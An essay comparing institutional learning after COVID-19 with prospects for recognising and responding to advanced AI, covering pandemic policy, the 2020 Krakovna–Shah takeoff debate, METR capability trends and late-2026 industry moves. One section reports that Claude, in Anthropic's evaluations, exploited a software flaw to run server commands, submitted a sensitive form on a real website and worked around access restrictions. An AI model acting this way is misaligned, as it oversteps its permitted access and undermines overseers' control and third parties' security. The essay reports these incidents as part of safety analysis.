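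The ban counts against claim C, the law of continued failure, only if it is a good ban. A rule that halts tuberculosis research and leaves private laboratories alone could easily be another failure. But in 2022 Soares counted the *lack* of a ban as a failure. If his defenders now count the ban as a failure too, they need to say what would count as a success, or no policy could ever be evidence against the claim. Judging by their reception among experts, the 2024 rules came closest to success, but the next president ordered their replacement before anyone could find out how well they worked.

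### The Pandemic Agreement

Soares's real standard was international coordination, where the record is worse. On 20 May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty on pandemic prevention and response. Countries cannot sign or ratify it yet because they have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits (WHO, 2026). Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop.

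The two sides don't trust each other to keep their promises. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes an African proposal under which samples and data would stay with countries or regions. Manufacturers would have to accept their conditions and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the European Union's proposal also includes binding contracts but differs on where the data should be held and when a company's obligations should begin.

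Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex and received another year. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked them to act with urgency because another pandemic was "a matter of when, not if". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September some delegations agreed there was no reason to rush. Negotiators met again in November, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is unlikely to ratify it.

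Countries did finish a more modest reform. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on outbreaks, came into force in September 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*. The US rejected them. The WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above its old alarm, so the word "pandemic", which prompted governments to act in March 2020, now has legal force. Grace thought institutions could build this kind of alarm.

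### Preparedness budgets

Almost six years after the outbreak, the LessWrong writer niplav argued Soares's case more angrily in *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*. According to niplav, governments spent trillions during the danger, made grand plans, and then quietly forgot them when preparation would have been cheap. In niplav's view, pandemics are "easy mode" because people get repeated natural warnings about them but may get only one about AI.

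The essay says that three large programmes ended up starved of funding, neglected or mostly forgotten. Its own figures tell a more mixed story.

| Programme | Announced | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US preparedness plan of 2022 | $88.2 billion | about $0.77 billion | under 1% |
| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority, 2022–2027 | about €4.5 billion | €3.64 billion so far | 81% |
| Pandemic Fund, which gives grants to poorer countries | $3 billion | nearly $3 billion committed | almost all |

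The essay's total of €3.28 billion for HERA omits the last of the four yearly amounts it lists. Those amounts fell from €1.28 billion to €0.36 billion, so niplav is right that the funding is shrinking. The table uses the official figure for the Pandemic Fund. The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that it has awarded $1.4 billion in grants and that countries requested more than six times what it had available. It has also struggled to raise more money. In November 2024, it had pledges of $982 million towards a target of $2 billion (Ravelo, 2024).

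Commenters pointed out that two of the three programmes had received most of their money. Congress had never agreed to the American plan, so it hadn't broken a promise. One commenter wondered whether people had forgotten the risk of another pandemic or had never cared about it. Another blamed voters, who reward politicians for visible help but seldom for preventing disasters. If so, the failure comes more from politicians' incentives than from incompetence, and another shock won't change those incentives for long.

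The essay estimates the health losses from COVID-19 in the US at about $5 trillion. If the chance of something similar is 1% a year, as one commenter supposed, the expected loss is roughly $50 billion a year. The American plan would have cost $17.6 billion a year for five years, so it would have needed to cut that loss by 35% to pay for itself on health alone. Congress could reasonably have doubted that it would. But Congress also didn't fund a plan a tenth of the size, which would have needed to cut the loss by only 3.5%.

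The US has also cut back on what worked best in the pandemic, mRNA vaccines like the one Moderna produced so quickly in 2020. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million.

In February 2026, WHO's answer to whether the world was better prepared was "yes and no". Another of niplav's commenters argued that spending is an imperfect measure of preparedness because some of the most useful reforms cost very little. For example, removing legal obstacles to trials that deliberately infect volunteers would take political effort but hardly any money.

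### What Taiwan and South Korea learned

Taiwan and South Korea are the best evidence that countries can learn from an outbreak. In 2003 SARS, a deadlier relative of COVID-19, spread through Taiwanese hospitals, and officials sealed one in Taipei with about a thousand people inside. The government set up a central command for epidemics the next year. On 31 December 2019, after news of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check the passengers. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths and had not locked down.

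South Korea had mishandled an outbreak more recently, in 2015, when a traveller brought home MERS, another coronavirus. It infected 186 people, 38 of whom died, and for more than two weeks the government refused to say which hospitals were affected. Afterwards, legislators gave health officials the power to trace patients through phone and bank-card records, and allowed the emergency use of tests that had not yet been fully approved. Regulators cleared a company's COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had 16 known cases. US regulators waited until 29 February to let most laboratories use their own tests. By the end of the year, South Korea had lost about 18 people per million to COVID-19, while Britain and the US had each lost more than a thousand per million.

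Past outbreaks don't explain all of this difference. Neither Japan nor New Zealand had a SARS or MERS epidemic, and Japan lost about 27 people per million and New Zealand about five. Canada, where SARS killed 44 people, lost about 400 per million. China suffered most from SARS and built a national reporting system so that local officials could not hide the next outbreak, but in December 2019 officials in Wuhan failed to use it properly. The death tolls are therefore weak evidence that countries learned from earlier outbreaks. South Korea's testing law is much better evidence, because legislators changed a particular rule after MERS and officials used it within weeks of the next emergency.

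South Korea fits the law of continued failure less well than Canada and China do. Its government handled MERS badly enough in 2015 to seem likely to fail again, but its response to COVID-19 five years later was among the best in the world. Yudkowsky's exception for institutions that do nearly everything right might cover South Korea, which already had good laboratories and whose worst mistakes in 2015 were few and easy to name. But to predict its success, someone would have had to judge in 2015 that the exception applied, when the failures were more obvious than the strengths.

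Even the countries that handled COVID-19 well had mostly learned how to fight their previous epidemic. Border checks, masks and contact tracing had stopped SARS in 2003, and Taiwan used all three very well against COVID-19. But it was slow to get vaccines, which had played no part in stopping SARS. When Taiwan's first large COVID-19 outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1% of its people had received a dose, and more than 800 had died by the end of the year.

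## How far the comparison with AI holds

Preparing for the last epidemic works only if the next one resembles it. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a similar worry about a slow takeoff, a path to advanced AI in which its effects grow over years, leaving time to see them and respond. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate.

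Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because institutions could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that institutions had all three advantages in the pandemic and that most used none of them.

Governments could learn from SARS, but COVID-19 also spread through people without symptoms, and many governments failed to adapt those lessons. General AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make earlier solutions fail. Western countries also had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. Krakovna saw little reason to expect governments to do more about general AI, which is harder to picture, if they skip cheap precautions against a danger that experts have described for years.

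Agreement about the danger also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling the virus "just like the flu", and dismissing it looked prudent, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI. If people kept dismissing each advance as not real AI, claim A (that no agreed sign of AGI will come in time) would hold even in a slow takeoff. She concluded that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

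South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions to her account, though she wrote only of "most" institutions. A later comment under her post added that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although Canada and Britain banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home. Institutions seem to get better at handling a danger that recurs in nearly the same form. How far the comparison holds depends heavily on whether AI failures will recur in this way.

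### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought they would. He believed that COVID-19 had brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the underlying causes of misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would change little as systems became more powerful.

The LessWrong user Raemon replied by listing failures on problems that officials already understood. US regulators had obstructed new tests. Hospitals had not begun reusing protective equipment, though they would obviously have to within a month. Governments had waited three weeks to lock down, though simple arithmetic was enough to see that they should hurry. Shah conceded that this cut against his objection and edited his comment to say so. The concession matters because novelty was the best excuse institutions had. If they also fail at familiar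 problems, they may fail at AI's problems even if those are familiar by the time they become deadly.

Shah kept two other objections, one of which was about time. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but short compared with the several years he expected people to have for decisions about AI. He added that AI might never produce the kind of acute crisis that makes governments decide quickly, which weakens the objection.

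Shah also objected that AI safety aims to prevent dangerous systems from being built, while governments in 2020 were trying to contain a virus that already existed. He said he would be quite pessimistic if the plan for AI were to notice failures in powerful systems and then mobilize. Krakovna replied that people can also prevent pandemics, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that such measures make pandemics less likely, but he doubted that anyone could eliminate them. He did not know whether the world had done too little before 2020, given what people knew then.

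If Shah is right about prevention, the lockdowns are the wrong evidence. Soares's argument from the weak control of risky virus research fits AI better, since it concerns a danger that people create and could choose not to create. The United States took more than six years to ban such research.

Raemon also pointed out that a couple of years before the decisive moment, several companies would probably have similar technology. Some would be careful, as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus, and others would lack the political will. AI is the harder case because New Zealand could close its border and stay largely safe while the virus spread elsewhere, but a careful AI company cannot protect itself or anyone else from a careless competitor's system. Another reader thought a slow takeoff might even be worse than a fast one, because safety work takes time and careless developers would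 have longer to overtake the careful ones.

### Two months for a virus, years for AI

Shah's point about time can be put into numbers. If cases double every five days, a two-month delay allows 12 doublings, which multiply cases by about 4,000. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a two-month delay multiplies it by about 1.5, and a two-year delay by about 100. Twelve doublings would take more than three and a half years.

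The trend itself is fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of 10% either way would still put the two-year factor between about 70 and 170. The lengths themselves are much less certain. Equal multiples of length also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

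More importantly, task length does not measure danger. As long as hospitals could cope, a thousand times as many infections meant roughly a thousand times as many deaths. Nobody knows how harm grows with the length of the tasks AI can do. A hundredfold increase might add little danger, or it might leave people unable to correct AI. The arithmetic supports only the claim that a two-month delay matters much less for AI, at its present pace, than it did for COVID-19. It gives no reason to think institutions would delay only two months, and more than six years have already passed since Shah made his argument in 2020.

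The pace may also be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

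She argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast to produce this result:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives a factor of four to nine.
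3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the factor towards ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Her estimate for labour depends on a deliberately simple model, and the staff's self-reported speed-up only weakly confirms it, because people easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

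Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also took METR's estimate as a reason to expect AGI sooner. They report that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Several of them had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. The whole group now expects that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 will be able to get better results from AI researchers alone than from the best human researchers working without AI. If this forecast is right, little remains of the time Shah was counting on.

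### Whether people will see it coming

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2020 debate, disagreed with Krakovna's comparison and thought a pandemic was more like a *fast* takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly after a long quiet period. In a slow takeoff, he expected AI to do much valuable work before anything went badly wrong, so people would notice it as easily as they notice cars. COVID-19 was harder to notice because showing that it was worse than flu took careful data analysis, most people did not see it harming everyone around them, and it mainly killed the old, whose deaths tend to get less attention.

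Another reader replied that the world had been through swine flu, bird flu and Ebola, and that Bill Gates and others had warned of worse. Krakovna agreed, but she accepted part of Barnett's criticism. She thought countries' readiness *before* 2020 was the better guide to a slow takeoff, and their reaction during 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months. This distinction makes Martin's late-reaction argument less reassuring for a slow takeoff, because the strong public response he described came only after the danger was close.

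Krakovna also doubted that visible effects of AI would end disagreement about its risks. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some people would take the risks more seriously, while others would point out that their robot wasn't trying to take over the world. She expected the share of worried people to grow steadily, but did not expect general agreement until late.

The argument over METR's figures in November 2026 went much as she predicted. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. One reconstruction suggested that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, about 12 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI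 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reported weak results where success depends on judgement. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

Both sides could be partly right, because Naam had little data from Anthropic and METR's assessment of faster research covered only Anthropic. Barnett was right that nobody would overlook AI itself. But even people who follow AI professionally and are looking at the same few months disagree about whether the best systems can be trusted with a day of work or only 15 minutes of it.

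Politics could make agreement harder still. Wei Dai, who had seriously overestimated the pandemic's death toll, argued under Krakovna's post that AI risk would become politicized and that dangerous AI would easily find human "allies" to obstruct an effective response. He thought better institutions would then require far-reaching democratic reforms, and assumed that people would already have made any easy ones. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post from near the end of the pandemic, also predicted widespread misinformation once AI affected politics. It still predicted a middling outcome, with partial fixes that would probably be good enough, because crises usually end that way. A commenter objected that the typical outcome is no comfort if people die in it. The objection is sound. Partial measures against COVID-19 saved many lives because preventing some infections helped even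 when others occurred, but a partial measure against an AI that has escaped human control might save nobody.

### An alarm with missing evidence

Grace had suggested that people could build an alarm for AI by choosing measurable thresholds in advance. Anthropic had done something close to this. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra summarizes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

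This alarm did not create common knowledge, for reasons that have little to do with embarrassment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders had to decide how far to trust it without seeing that evidence. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even insiders could not be sure what it showed.

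This case supports Claim A fairly well. A threshold existed, an independent group investigated it, and people still could not agree whether Anthropic had crossed it. But much of the uncertainty came from Anthropic's decision to withhold evidence, which a law or a different agreement could change. Yudkowsky had argued that the nature of research would keep the signs of AGI open to dispute, but in this case some signs stayed open to dispute because they were commercially valuable.

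### Alarm, action and dispute in late 2026

The clearest action came after a series of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and the cases were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

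Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Сизов (2026) adds in a Ukrainian account, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that access was to stay off until the company was confident it could control its agents.

This partly answers Krakovna, since a developer noticed a warning sign and took a precaution before anybody suffered serious harm. It is also the kind of learning from weaker systems that Shah hoped for. But the precaution applied only to Anthropic's own tests, and the company found the cases only in a review that had begun in July. Preventing failures, as Shah wanted, would require developers to know what their systems are doing as they do it.

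By the end of November, some of the AI industry's top leaders were expressing alarm. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, and that companies would have to demonstrate safeguards before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

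In 2020 Shah argued that if alignment proved impossible, people could coordinate not to build powerful AI. Altman and Brockman's statement makes such coordination look more plausible now, because leaders of a major developer have publicly accepted the principle. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their proposal binds no one until competitors accept it.

Naam disputes that superintelligence is close. He calls AI's real abilities impressive, but he thinks data from OpenAI and Google contradict the charts suggesting that superintelligence is imminent, and he wants developers to publish much more. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor is also cautious. According to Newsroom America, he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

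Naam takes AI seriously and asks for better evidence about it, so his dissent is different from calling COVID-19 "just like the flu". He disagrees with Cotra and Lifland about how fast AI is improving. This is still a serious disagreement for claim A, because someone who expects AI to take over research in 2027 has reason to stop or slow development now, while someone who expects much slower progress can rely more on adapting along the way.

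### February 2020 as a warning

Some writers skip the argument about evidence and appeal to readers' memories. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, opened his essay *Something Big Is Happening* (February 2026) by asking readers to think back to February 2020. He told them AI was now at the stage where warnings seem overblown, and that what was coming was much bigger than COVID-19. He mostly gave practical advice, telling readers to learn to use the best AI tools and build savings.

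The comparison is persuasive mainly because readers know how 2020 turned out. Someone could have described the 2009 swine flu in the same words, and few people remember how they spent the month before it arrived. False warnings also sound exaggerated, so sounding exaggerated is no evidence that a warning is true. The timing also differs. Britain locked down less than four weeks after Falkovich's essay, but about nine months after Shumer's, Naam and Cotra still disagreed about what AI can do.

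In 2020, people who stayed at home protected themselves and also slowed the epidemic. Following Shumer's advice to learn to use AI may protect someone's career, but it does nothing to keep AI under human control, and it adds to the demand that funds the next system.
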